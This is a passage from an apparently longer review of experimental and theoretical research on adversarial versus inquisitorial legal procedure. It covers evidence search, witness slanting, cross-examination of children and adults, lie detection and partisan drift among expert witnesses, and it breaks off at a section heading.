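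Partisans bought about as many facts as neutral lawyers did when half or three-quarters of the facts helped their client. When only a quarter did, partisans bought more, averaging 24.5 facts against a neutral opponent and 27.5 against another partisan, compared with 19.0 and 21.5 for neutral lawyers. They then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while the neutral lawyers passed on nearly the same mix as they had found. The judge did not receive more facts under adversarial procedure. Pairs of lawyers presented about 18 to 20 different facts on average under every arrangement, and the differences were not reliable.

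The arrangements differed in the balance of facts that reached the judge. The first number in each pair in this table is the share of facts that helped one side, which in the middle column is the partisan's side.

| Facts the lawyers found | Presented by two neutral lawyers | Presented by one partisan and one neutral lawyer | Presented by two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
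| 25–75 | about 25–75 | about 33–67 | about 36–64 |

The difference in how much the two sides searched almost fully accounts for the shift from 25–75 to 36–64. When both sides were partisans, the one with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, a quarter of them helpful, and so had about 7 to present. The one with the stronger case bought 17.0 facts, three-quarters of them helpful, and so had about 13. The weaker side's share of those 20 facts was 35 per cent. If both had searched equally hard and presented only the facts that helped them, the judge would have received the same 25–75 mix that the lawyers had found. In the coin-tossing version of Froeb and Kobayashi's model, litigants toss equally often when the jury has no prior view. In the experiment, law students with the stronger case searched less, apparently because they felt that they had enough evidence.

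Lind and colleagues see the shift as protection against what they call sampling error, where the evidence the lawyers happen to find is not typical of all the evidence that exists. Suppose the full evidence is evenly balanced, but by chance only 25 per cent of what the lawyers find favours one side. Two neutral lawyers pass this error on to the judge, while two partisans present a mix in which 36 per cent favours that side, which is closer to the truth. But if the full evidence favours the other side by 75 to 25, the neutral lawyers represent it accurately, and the partisans make a strong claim look weaker than it is. Lind and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in a footnote. The judge receives the same 36–64 mix in both situations, so she cannot tell whether the partisans have corrected an error or introduced one.

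Whether the protection is worth the cost depends on how erratic the search is. Suppose that the true mix varies from case to case around an even split, and that partisans always pull what they find towards the middle as strongly as here, leaving 56 per cent of its distance from 50. Let V be the variance of the true mix across cases, and N the variance that luck adds during the search. The average squared error in the mix that reaches the judge is then

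0.44²V + 0.56²N,

compared with N if the lawyers pass on exactly what they found. The partisans do better when N is more than about 0.28V. They therefore help when much depends on which witnesses turn up, and do harm when a thorough investigation has already found nearly everything. A judge who knew how erratic the search was could make the correction herself from a neutral report, but a lay judge is unlikely to know.

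This experiment shows what a judge would have received, but not whether she would have decided correctly, because nobody decided the case. The students worked in separate cubicles and the researchers paired them afterwards, with only five to ten pairs for each arrangement.

A smaller finding was that the partisans passed on slightly more damaging facts when they believed their opponent was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues suggest that stronger motivation led them to mistake some damaging facts for helpful ones. Consistent with this, students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured their side tended to pass on more of the facts that hurt it. Later research also suggests that advocates come to believe in the side they are given. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a classroom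 argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions of the outcome leaned substantially towards that side. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that an adversarial role distorts both how people in the legal system interpret evidence and what they believe about the case. A lawyer biased in this way may pass on some damaging evidence by accident, but is also less likely to recognise a weak case.

### Witnesses who lean towards one side

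These two experiments presented the facts as fixed sentences, but a witness's account can change before it reaches the court. Under adversarial procedure, witnesses often tell their story in a lawyer's office first. Damaska expects them to adapt to what the lawyer seems to want and to fill gaps in their memory with details that suit the lawyer's case. By the trial, they may sincerely remember those details as things they saw.

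Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, ran two studies with psychology students, with 52 acting as witnesses in the first and 51 in the second. The witnesses watched a film of a fight. Each then had an interview with another student, who played a lawyer either working for one of the parties or neutral, and testified a week after seeing the fight. In both studies, witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony in favour of that lawyer's client, although they had no stake in the case themselves. The slant affected the judgments of people who had not seen the film and had to decide the facts and responsibility from the testimony alone.

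The testimony depended heavily on the lawyer's personality. Sheppard and Vidmar measured how Machiavellian each lawyer was, meaning how ready to manipulate other people. Partisan lawyers who scored low often obtained testimony unfavourable to their own clients, so assigning a lawyer to a side did not by itself ensure helpful testimony. The lawyers who are best at winning may pose the greatest risk to the evidence.

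Vidmar and Laird (1983) found that witnesses slanted their accounts once one side had called them. If being called by one side is enough to cause the slant, banning witness rehearsal would not remove it. A court would also have to stop treating witnesses as belonging to a party.

Opposed advocates may correct some of this slanting. If each side calls a witness to the same event and the two accounts are slanted equally in opposite directions, a judge who settles halfway between them will be about right. This doesn't work when only one person saw the event. It can also fail with two witnesses, because a judge who notices that they contradict each other may distrust both, even though their memories were fairly accurate before they spoke to the lawyers.

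### Hidden facts, with and without a clue

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) compared whole procedures in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, measuring whether a hidden fact came out and whether the decision was accurate. Of the two parties, the one who ought to lose, called "Mr. Wrong", had information that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the parties had complete control over developing and presenting the facts, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled both the inquiry and the decision, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

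The researchers also varied what the other party, "Mr. Right", knew. When only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about what his opponent was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

An invented example helps explain the reversal. A buyer is suing the seller of a used car that has a hidden fault in one of ten areas. Only the seller knows that the fault is water damage, and he will admit it only if somebody asks about water. An inquisitorial judge has time to ask about six areas, so she has a 60 per cent chance of finding the fault. In an adversarial trial, the buyer has no idea where to look and needs most of his time to present his own case. He can ask about only three areas, so his chance is 30 per cent.

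Now suppose the buyer once noticed a damp smell, which narrows the possibilities to two areas. With three questions, he then always finds the fault, while a judge who has not heard about the smell still finds it 60 per cent of the time. The buyer also has more reason than the judge to persist if the seller gives a vague answer, since he gets the money if the truth comes out.

In this example, the judge would do as well as the buyer if he told her about the smell. The adversarial advantage therefore depends partly on how much of the parties' knowledge reaches the questioner. Real inquisitorial procedure gives the parties more ways to pass on a clue than a mere witness would have, but a lead can still go undiscovered, as the neighbour's grudge did in the German version of Murray's exercise.

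The result also qualifies Milgrom and Roberts's argument that opposed parties correct each other's omissions because both have the documents. In the experiment by Block and colleagues, Mr. Right needed only a clue about the subject of the discrediting evidence, not the evidence itself. Pre-trial disclosure of documents can supply such clues, so it may matter as much for the questions parties then think to ask as for the documents themselves.

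### Decisions when nothing decisive emerges

In some of these trials, the hidden fact never came out, so the referee had to decide without it. Shin predicted that adversarial procedure would do better in such cases, because a judge who knows which party is better informed can draw an inference from that party's silence. Block and Parker tested this theory on part of the same data in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (2000), later published as *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004). The referees did not reason as Shin had supposed, and contrary to his prediction, inquisitorial decisions were more accurate when the decisive fact stayed hidden.

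Adversarial referees were also more inclined than inquisitorial ones to split the disputed amount equally. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's model, in which two advocates often leave the decision-maker with a middle course. But splitting can misplace more money than ruling for the side that is more likely to be right. In the earlier example of Shin's argument, the plaintiff's claim had a 0.25 chance of being true when both sides were silent. If $100 is at stake, a judge who gives all of it to the defendant is wrong in a quarter of cases and so misplaces $25 per case on average, while one who splits it equally misplaces $50 in every case.

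This result is weaker evidence than the comparison of the full procedures, and it comes from the same participants, so it does not independently confirm that comparison. The fact also stayed hidden in different cases under the two procedures, and those cases may have differed in difficulty. Still, the result casts doubt on whether ordinary people draw the inference that Shin's argument depends on.

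### Spending, settlement and care

Procedure also affects what people do before a trial. In an experiment in Lausanne, economists had 234 students play doctors and patients. A doctor could pay for extra care, which reduced the chance of harming the patient from 50 to 10 per cent. A harmed patient sued for 100 units of play money, and both sides decided how much to spend on the case. The side with the better claim, such as a doctor who had taken extra care, had a head start and won unless the other side outspent it by more than that amount. The economists set the head start at 20 units to represent adversarial procedure and at 70 to represent inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge's own inquiry counts for more.

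When the parties could not settle, each spent an average of 53.1 units under adversarial procedure and 40.6 under inquisitorial procedure, more than the predicted 40 and 15. In another version, the parties could settle first, and 51.0 per cent did so under adversarial procedure, compared with 43.5 per cent under inquisitorial procedure. Theory predicts a difference in this direction because settling saves more under adversarial procedure. The two sides should together spend 80 units on a trial under adversarial procedure, where the head start is small, and only 30 under inquisitorial procedure, where it is large.

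When no settlement was possible, 56.0 per cent of doctors took care under inquisitorial procedure, compared with 44.6 per cent under adversarial procedure. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant when the parties could settle. In an analysis that allowed for the cost of care, the procedure had no significant effect. Careful doctors also won more often, and careless ones less often, under inquisitorial procedure. These results are weak evidence about whether judges find the truth, because the rules always gave the head start to the party in the right. A judge whose own inquiry favoured the wrong party would give that party the head start. She would still reduce spending, but would produce more wrong verdicts as her influence grew.

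### Objections to the experiments

Most of the lawyers in these experiments were students, and the parties in Lausanne had no lawyers at all. Sheppard and Vidmar argue that their result is therefore conservative, since trained lawyers should be more persuasive when they interview witnesses. That is plausible for the interview, but a real trial also has a trained lawyer on the other side, and Sheppard and Vidmar accept that real procedures may have safeguards that a simulation lacks. Inexperience is a more serious problem when an experiment compares whole procedures, because a procedure may do badly only because nobody involved knows how to use it. Damaska mentions a Croatian court that tried in the 1960s to have the parties, rather than the judge, question witnesses, but preparation was poor and the attempt "ended in a fiasco".

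The experiments also simplify the inquisitor's role. In the 1972 study, the supposedly inquisitorial judge only listened, whereas Damaska sees the judge's own questioning of witnesses as the essence of inquisitorial procedure. Thibaut and colleagues knew that their version was not pure, but thought it was a considerable move in the right direction. Damaska replies that without an active judge, none of the procedure's possible advantages remain. This objection applies less to the experiment by Block and colleagues, in which the referee ran the inquiry.

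An active judge has problems of her own, which the 1972 study could not have detected either. She needs to know something about the case to ask useful questions, so on the Continent she receives a file summarising what the witnesses are likely to say. Damaska warns that reading the file leads her to form a theory early, which then shapes her questions and makes her more receptive to answers that agree with it. A passive judge can suspend judgement for longer, but may be unable to ask a question that would have settled her doubts.

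Damaska proposed an experiment to address several of these objections. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a fatal accident caused by a drunken driver, and list every fact that a viewer could observe. People who had watched the film would testify before judges, some of whom the researchers had led to expect guilt. In some trials the judge would question the witnesses, and in others skilled lawyers would prepare and examine them. Each judge would then write detailed findings, which the researchers would compare with the list. They could also plant a false witness to test how far each procedure lets a lie distort the outcome. Sheppard and Vidmar carried out part of this plan by using a film and delayed testimony, but their fact-finders only received the testimony and could not question anyone.

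Another difficulty is that much of the psychological research on procedure asks which procedure people prefer. In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues studied how participants see different procedures and how this relates to their preferences, reasoning that a democracy needs procedures that people accept. Such findings are sometimes cited in favour of adversarial trials, but they measure acceptance rather than accuracy. Thibaut and Walker themselves later argued, in *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), that a neutral third party should control both the inquiry and the decision when the aim is to find the truth, and that the parties should control the presentation of their case when the aim is a just division between conflicting interests. Sevier (2014) found that the public similarly associated inquisitorial procedure more with accuracy and adversarial procedure more with fairness. But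 their view of accuracy is only an opinion, and most of them have probably never seen trials under both systems.

### The dispute over German civil procedure

In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), the legal scholar John Langbein drew on German court practice to argue that American civil courts would do better if judges investigated the facts and lawyers for both sides checked the judges' work. His main complaint was that partisans distort evidence before a court hears it, particularly by coaching witnesses and hiring experts for their side. He also valued the way German courts hear a case in stages. The court can begin with the issue most likely to end the dispute, and if that issue decides the case, nobody has to prepare the rest. American lawyers have to prepare every issue before a single concentrated trial.

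Allen and colleagues (1988) replied to Langbein by calling for "more details and fewer generalities" in comparative scholarship. They stressed how hard it is to compare the efficiency, accuracy or fairness of two systems. Langbein could describe how German judges work and explain why their methods should distort evidence less, but this does not establish how often their judgments match what happened.

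The experiments support Langbein most on witnesses. Sheppard and Vidmar observed the distortion he feared, and it reached the fact-finder. The experiments support him less on the search for evidence. The neutral lawyers in the 1973 study passed on an unlucky sample unchanged, and Block and colleagues' referee did worse than the parties when one party had a clue. Damaska, who knew both traditions, thought continental criminal courts probably receive somewhat more information, because the parties cannot agree to leave facts out and fewer rules exclude evidence. He added that this information might be less reliable.

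A legal system could therefore keep lawyers from preparing witnesses and still let the parties choose the evidence, roughly as German civil courts do.

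## Cross-examination and the exposure of false testimony

Common law courts rely on the opposing lawyer to expose false testimony. After a witness has answered questions from the side that called her, the other side's lawyer cross-examines her. He tries to get answers that help his own case and to discredit the rest of her testimony. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He also warned, in a passage that Fluet and Lanzi (2026) quote in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, that a lawyer can do anything with cross-examination and "may make the truth appear like falsehood". Langbein called Wigmore's praise "nothing more than an article of faith", in a sentence that Bryant places at the head of *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*.

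In *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981), the US Supreme Court cited Wigmore when it held that cross-examination was a sufficient test of eyewitness identifications. Yet Wigmore remarked that lawyers seldom thought about why cross-examination should work.

### What the questions do to a witness

A cross-examiner needs to control what the witness says. Witnesses at an adversarial trial may only answer the lawyers' questions, and may not tell their story freely or argue (Ainsworth, 2017, *Procedural Justice and the Discursive Construction of Narratives at Trial*). Most cross-examination questions are leading, meaning they suggest the answer. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, quotes one from a trial: "You never got into the front seat at any stage, did you?" A liar who answers a series of these questions commits himself to details that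 a document or another witness may contradict, although he can protect himself by denying everything. An honest witness who is unsure may agree because she assumes the lawyer knows something she has forgotten.

Lawyers also confront witnesses with their earlier statements. This can catch a liar who has lost track of his story. But honest accounts also vary between tellings, and a well-rehearsed lie may vary less. Suppose 20 of 100 witnesses are lying, and 60 per cent of liars and 40 per cent of honest witnesses contradict themselves. A juror who disbelieves everyone who does so will disbelieve 12 liars and 32 honest witnesses, and so be wrong about nearly three-quarters of them.

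Asking a witness for details forces a liar to invent facts that the other side can check. It works badly on people who remember an event well but not every part of it. Zajac and colleagues mention a child who said she had suffered abuse over four years and was questioned about what she was wearing on one particular day. People who have lived through repeated events tend to remember what the occasions had in common.

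Handbooks also warn lawyers against asking one question too many. Suppose a witness says she recognised a man across the street. The cross-examining lawyer establishes that it was night and she was not wearing her glasses, then sits down. If he had asked how she could recognise anybody, she might have explained that the man was standing under a street lamp and that she needs glasses only for reading. Stopping early prevents a liar from improvising an excuse, but it also prevents an honest witness from giving a good reason. The lawyer who called her can ask for it afterwards, in re-examination (redirect examination in the United States).

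Other questions attack the witness's motives. In one study of 26 transcripts from child abuse trials, the defence lawyer suggested in 65 per cent of them that the child had an ulterior motive, most often revenge. Such questions can uncover a real bias, such as the neighbour's grudge in Murray's exercise, but a lawyer who does not already know of a bias can only hint at one. None of these techniques is likely to shake a witness who is honestly mistaken and entirely confident.

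### A test that honest witnesses sometimes fail

In Fluet and Lanzi's model, cross-examination can leave a court no more accurate even if the court understands the lawyers' tactics. The plaintiff bears the burden of proof. As in Shin's model, the parties can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Each party first chooses how much to spend on searching for the evidence, and spending more raises its chance of finding it. The evidence consists of either one document or two, and only a party that has found it knows which. The first document is a fallible guide to who is right, and the second, if it exists, is conclusive.

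A plaintiff who has one document that supports his claim and another that disproves it shows the court only the first. If the defendant has found the same evidence, he produces the second document and wins. Otherwise, the court sees one document favouring the plaintiff and nothing from the defendant. Fluet and Lanzi concentrate on cases in which the court would then rule for the plaintiff, because it thinks concealment is possible but too unlikely to change its ruling.

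The defendant's lawyer now questions the plaintiff about whether he has held something back. In the model, this questioning is a test that the plaintiff passes or fails. No available test is perfect, so some plaintiffs who have shown everything fail, and some who are hiding a document pass. The lawyer designs the questions to make failure as likely as possible without failing so many honest plaintiffs that a court that understood this would disregard the result.

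Cross-examination can shift errors from one side to the other without reducing the total, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 280 plaintiffs have each shown one favourable document and faced a silent defendant. Of these, 240 have shown everything, and 160 of the 240 are in the right. The other 40 are hiding a document that proves them wrong. If the court rules for all 280, it makes 120 errors. The lawyers then find a line of questioning that 80 per cent of the concealing plaintiffs fail, along with 40 per cent of the honest ones, whether or not their claims are good. The 128 who fail include 96 honest plaintiffs and 32 concealing ones. Half of the 128 are in the right, which gives the court just enough doubt to rule against them all. It now wrongly rejects 64 good claims and still accepts 56 bad ones, which again makes 120 errors.

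Re-examination lets the plaintiff's own lawyer question plaintiffs who failed cross-examination and rescue those who look better on closer inspection. Suppose that afterwards only 24 honest plaintiffs and 24 concealing ones still fail. Of these 48, 16 are in the right and 32 in the wrong, so the court makes 104 errors. Re-examination also rescues 8 plaintiffs who were hiding a document, but the honest plaintiffs it rescues outweigh them. In the model, the cross-examiner foresees this and asks the narrower questions from the start.

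So far the parties have had the same evidence under every procedure. But a party that expects cross-examination also searches differently. The defendant searches less because he can attack the plaintiff's evidence instead of finding his own. The plaintiff searches less because whatever he finds is less likely to win. Fluet and Lanzi calculate the combined effect for one set of assumptions:

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Concealing plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
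|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and re-examination | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

A court with direct access to all the evidence would be right 85 per cent of the time. Cross-examination alone moves the court's accuracy further below that figure, and adding re-examination raises it to slightly above its level with no questioning. Both sides still search less than they would without any questioning. If the questions more readily make people look evasive, but discriminate equally well overall, the court is right in 71.7 per cent of cases with cross-examination alone and 76.0 per cent with both, and would do better to allow no questioning. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a tribunal should either allow no examination or follow cross-examination with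 re-examination or a substitute, such as questions from the judge.

The cross-examiner in the model sometimes knows that the plaintiff has hidden nothing, but questions him anyway to make the court suspect that he has. Fluet and Lanzi accept that this would be unethical, and they reach the same conclusions with an honest lawyer. A more serious difficulty in applying the model to lay judges is that its court knows how often honest people stumble under cross-examination. If a jury took every stumble as proof of concealment, nothing would limit the cross-examiner. In the example, a lawyer who could make all 280 plaintiffs stumble would win every case, and the jury would decide 160 of them wrongly.

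### Witnesses to events that researchers staged

Psychologists have arranged events and later cross-examined the people who took part, to try to measure how often honest witnesses give way. Zajac and Hayne (2003) took children aged five and six on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer let each child describe the visit freely and then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after the interview, the children watched a video of it, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. The script, based on court transcripts, included statements such as "I think someone just told you to say that."

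Zajac and colleagues report that 85 per cent of the children changed at least one answer and 33 per cent changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a wrong one, and their accuracy afterwards did not differ significantly from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a repeat of the experiment with nine- and ten-year-olds (2006), the children made fewer changes and were more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, but they still changed 43 per cent of their correct answers.

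Whether such changes help depends on how accurate the witness was to begin with. Let a be the share of her yes-or-no answers that are correct at first, c the share of correct answers that she abandons, and w the share of wrong answers that she corrects. Her accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w,

which is higher than a only if a is less than w / (w + c). The younger children abandoned correct and wrong answers equally readily, so cross-examination could help only those who had done worse than a coin toss. For the older children c was 0.43. Even if they had corrected every wrong answer, cross-examination would have made them less accurate as a group if more than 70 per cent of their first answers were correct. A good witness has many correct answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct.

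Children can also become less accurate in a second interview because time has passed or because they take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. O'Neill and Zajac (2012) therefore asked some children the original questions again in neutral form. These children became less accurate too, but the drop was several times greater among children who were cross-examined. Righarts and colleagues found that children cross-examined one to three days after the first interview did just as badly as those cross-examined after eight months.

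Righarts and colleagues also asked the original questions a third time, a week after the cross-examination. The children's accuracy returned to its earlier level, so most of them had apparently given in under cross-examination without forgetting what happened. This suggests that re-examination could restore much of the lost accuracy, as in Fluet and Lanzi's model. But the last interviewer had been present at the original event, which may have made honest answers easier. Zajac and colleagues also note from transcripts of real trials that lawyers do not always re-examine a child, even after she has retracted something important.

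These interviewers followed a script and were not lawyers. Henry, Crane and colleagues (2021), in *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children*, instead recruited six barristers with an average of 15 years' experience in criminal law. The 176 children in the study had watched a staged theft in which one man took another's keys or phone. About 11 months later, each child listened to a recording of his or her interview, and a barrister then cross-examined the child from a defence statement that contained seven false claims. The barristers could follow up an answer or press a point as they would in court. Ninety-four per cent of the children agreed with at least one false claim. They could still have rejected most of the claims, because a child with a one-in-three chance of agreeing with each claim would agree with at least one 94 per cent of the time if the seven answers were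 independent.

Adults also change their answers under cross-examination, although the evidence about them is more limited. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011), 22 students watched a video of a staged theft. Some watched in pairs and discussed it afterwards, without knowing that their partner had seen a slightly different version. Their first reports were less accurate than those of students who had watched alone. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined every student and tried to change their account on four points. Sixteen of the 22 changed at least one, and nobody changed all four. The students altered both correct and incorrect answers, and their accuracy fell by 26 per cent. The two groups were then equally accurate, so cross-examination had removed a difference in reliability that would have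 mattered to a jury.

A larger online experiment had less discouraging results. Adults watched a series of images of a woman stealing things from a university department and answered 20 questions about it. A few days later, 151 of them answered a mixture of plain and cross-examination-style questions. They abandoned 724 of their correct answers (32 per cent) and corrected 369 of their wrong ones (53 per cent). Overall accuracy fell from about 77 to 65 per cent. But accuracy also fell, from 73 to 65 per cent, in a comparison group that answered only plain questions, so cross-examination explains only part of the drop.

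In that experiment, negative and double-negative questions, such as "Is it not right that the lockers were not blue?", did the most harm, apparently because people who remembered the colour said "yes" when they meant "no", or the reverse. Leading questions did no significant harm. In a second experiment, participants who had correctly rejected a false suggestion changed their answer in only 13 of 255 cases after learning that most people disagreed with them. Rejecting a suggestion on a screen may be easier than contradicting a barrister in person.

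### How well anyone detects lies

Nearly all these experiments used honest witnesses, so they measure the harm that cross-examination does but provide little evidence about the good it might do by exposing liars. Fogliati and Bussey tested both honest and lying witnesses in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*. They coached some children to accuse a person of something the children had not seen, and others to deny something they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and received no coaching. Most of the coached children lied in the first interview. In the second, more of the liars told the truth under cross-examination than under a repeat of the ordinary questions. But cross-examination also led uncoached children to withdraw true accusations, and made the children less accurate about neutral events.

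A court without cross-examination would still have to judge who was telling the truth, and people do this badly unaided. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people with no special training or aids judged whether others were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the true statements. At those rates, if half of all statements are lies, about 55 per cent of the statements judged to be lies really are.

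In Fluet and Lanzi's terms, unaided judgement is a test that 47 per cent of liars and 39 per cent of honest people fail. The tests in the table above discriminate far better. In the example of the 280 plaintiffs, the court changed its mind only because concealing plaintiffs were at least twice as likely to fail as honest ones. A ratio of 47 to 39 would not have changed any decision. Cross-examination therefore has to produce something more informative than the witness's manner, such as a contradiction that other evidence can confirm. The people in Bond and DePaulo's data usually judged strangers without such evidence, so their results show how little people can learn from manner alone.

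There is some evidence that cross-examination helps the people who watch it. Turtle and Wells (1988) asked children and adults about a film of a simulated abduction, and found their answers less accurate under cross-examination than under ordinary questioning. But mock jurors who watched recordings and had to work out what had happened found the cross-examinations more helpful. A witness's hesitation may have indicated which parts of her account were weak, even if her answers were less accurate.

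In the online experiment with adults, about 77 per cent of participants' first answers were correct. Of the answers they later changed, 66 per cent had been correct, compared with 83 per cent of those they kept. A change of answer is therefore some evidence against the original, but at these rates a juror who rejects every answer that a witness abandons will be wrong about two-thirds of the time. Mock jurors tend to conclude that an adult who contradicts herself was not telling the truth in the first place.

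Jurors may be more forgiving with children. In an experiment by Zajac and Hayne (2012), a child's retraction lowered the conviction rate when the questions suited her age, but had no significant effect when they did not. Evans, Lee and Lyon (2009) analysed transcripts of 46 child sexual abuse trials and found that complicated cross-examination was associated with guilty verdicts. Jurors may have sympathised with the child or admired one who held out. But the questions may not have caused the verdicts, because defence lawyers may resort to confusing questions when the case against their client is already strong.

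### Reforms and their evaluations

Most reforms concern children, and the simplest is to cross-examine them earlier. England began a pilot scheme for pre-recorded cross-examination in 2014 and later extended it to all Crown Courts. At a hearing beforehand, the judge can restrict the questions. Henry and colleagues cite two evaluations, which found that lawyers asked children simpler questions and fewer suggestive ones under the scheme. This is probably an improvement, but the evaluations counted types of question and could not check whether the answers were true. Since children also do badly when cross-examined within days, the restrictions on questions may matter more than the earlier date.

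Another reform gives the child an intermediary, a trained professional who helps the child and the lawyers understand each other. In England, the intermediary may suggest simpler wording, whereas in Norway the intermediary repeats the lawyer's questions exactly. In Henry and colleagues' experiment, children with an English intermediary agreed with significantly fewer of the barristers' false claims. Part of the benefit may have come from the intermediaries' help at the children's first interviews.

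All seven of the barristers' disputed claims were false, so any resistance from a child counted as success. In a real trial, the barrister's claims may be true. Zajac and colleagues point out that nobody knows how an intermediary would affect a child whose original account was mistaken or invented. Fogliati and Bussey's coached children gave up their lies under pressure, and an intermediary who reduced that pressure might have helped some of them keep lying.

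Training has largely failed to make lawyers' questions clearer, perhaps because some lawyers confuse witnesses on purpose. Judges can already stop improper questions, and in one survey over 87 per cent said that they monitored the questions put to children. Yet in 26 New Zealand transcripts, nobody intervened to protect a child from an inappropriate question. Judges may fear looking biased, and some think it is acceptable to distress a child in order to test her evidence.

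Letting the judge ask the questions, as German courts do, would be a more thorough change. Ainsworth describes this style of questioning as much less controlling, so it should cause fewer honest witnesses to give wrong answers. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, a neutral examiner who can ask the same questions extracts as much information as a cross-examiner and a re-examiner together. But like the referees in Block and colleagues' experiment, a neutral examiner may lack a clue that one of the parties has.

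One proposal for disciplinary hearings about sexual assault at American colleges is meant to combine the two methods. The accused student would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would ask the ones most likely to clarify the case. The examiner would have the student's leads but might press an evasive witness less hard than the student's own lawyer would.

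## How lay judges handle conflicting experts

An expert witness may give a court opinions as well as facts, for instance that a chemical caused the plaintiff's cancer. Jurors can use ordinary experience to judge a neighbour's account of a car crash, but most have no comparable experience to help them when two scientists disagree about toxicology. Conflicting expert testimony is the courtroom situation closest to AI debate, in which both debaters may understand the question better than the judge.

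Disagreements between experts are common in civil trials. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 American civil trials. Experts testified in 86 per cent of them, with nearly four per trial on average, and in 57 per cent the two sides called opposing experts from the same general field.

Hearing a second expert can make a lay judge more accurate, so that she believes sound testimony more readily than unsound testimony. It can also make her more sceptical, so that she believes both kinds less. Or it can confuse her, so that she can't follow the testimony and decides on other grounds, such as which expert has the better job. A change in verdicts alone does not show which of these happened.

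### How lawyers choose experts and judges screen them

In adversarial trials, each side hires and pays its own experts. In the United States the fee generally may not depend on the verdict, but lawyers are unlikely to rehire an expert who disappoints them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, prosecutors and defence lawyers seek out psychologists and psychiatrists whom they expect to support their side.

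The judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert. The psychologist Margaret Kovera recounts the history of the American rules in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. For decades, many judges admitted scientific evidence if the relevant scientists generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to assess whether the science was reliable and relevant. It suggested that they consider whether a test could prove the theory false, how often the method errs, whether other scientists had reviewed the research, and whether the field accepted it. The Court expected cross-examination, opposing experts and instructions on the burden of proof to protect the jury from any bad science that got through.

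Some judges continued to leave doubts about an expert's methods to the jury. A 2023 amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, therefore spells out that the side offering an expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. One requirement is that the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of sound methods to the facts of the case.

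The amendment makes clear who has to persuade the judge, but she still has to recognise a bad study. In an experiment by Kovera and McAuliff (2000), judges read about a psychologist's study of how sexually suggestive material affected men's behaviour towards women at work. Some read a sound version, while others read one with a serious flaw, such as no control group (men who had not seen the material) or a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result). The judges were as likely to admit the flawed study as the sound one.

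Lawyers did no better with the same materials. Ninety-five per cent said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, and the quality of the study made no difference, so their objections would not help a judge tell sound research from flawed research. Their plans for cross-examination rarely mentioned the flaws, and they questioned the validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones.

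### Experts who drift towards their own side

In a real case, an expert may favour the side that hired him because its lawyers picked him for his views. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, removed this explanation by assigning the experts to sides themselves. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous offenders were from the same four files, using two standard scoring systems. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Big Think reported that the files came from real past cases.

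Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap.

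Lawyers also choose which experts to call, and this can push the two sides' experts further apart than this drift does. Suppose honest experts would give an offender an average score of 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and that working for a side moves an expert's score 4.25 points in its favour, which reproduces the largest gap. If each side consults five experts and calls the most favourable one, the court hears scores of about 66 and 34. Without the drift, it would still hear about 62 and 38. Two honest experts picked at random would differ by only about 11 points.

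The experts seem to have been unaware of their drift. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores for comparison, but that this did little to make them aware of it. Spamann's law students also came to believe in the side he had assigned them. Cross-examination is unlikely to shake an expert who believes his own score, or any other honestly mistaken witness.

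### Whether an opposing expert exposes a flawed study

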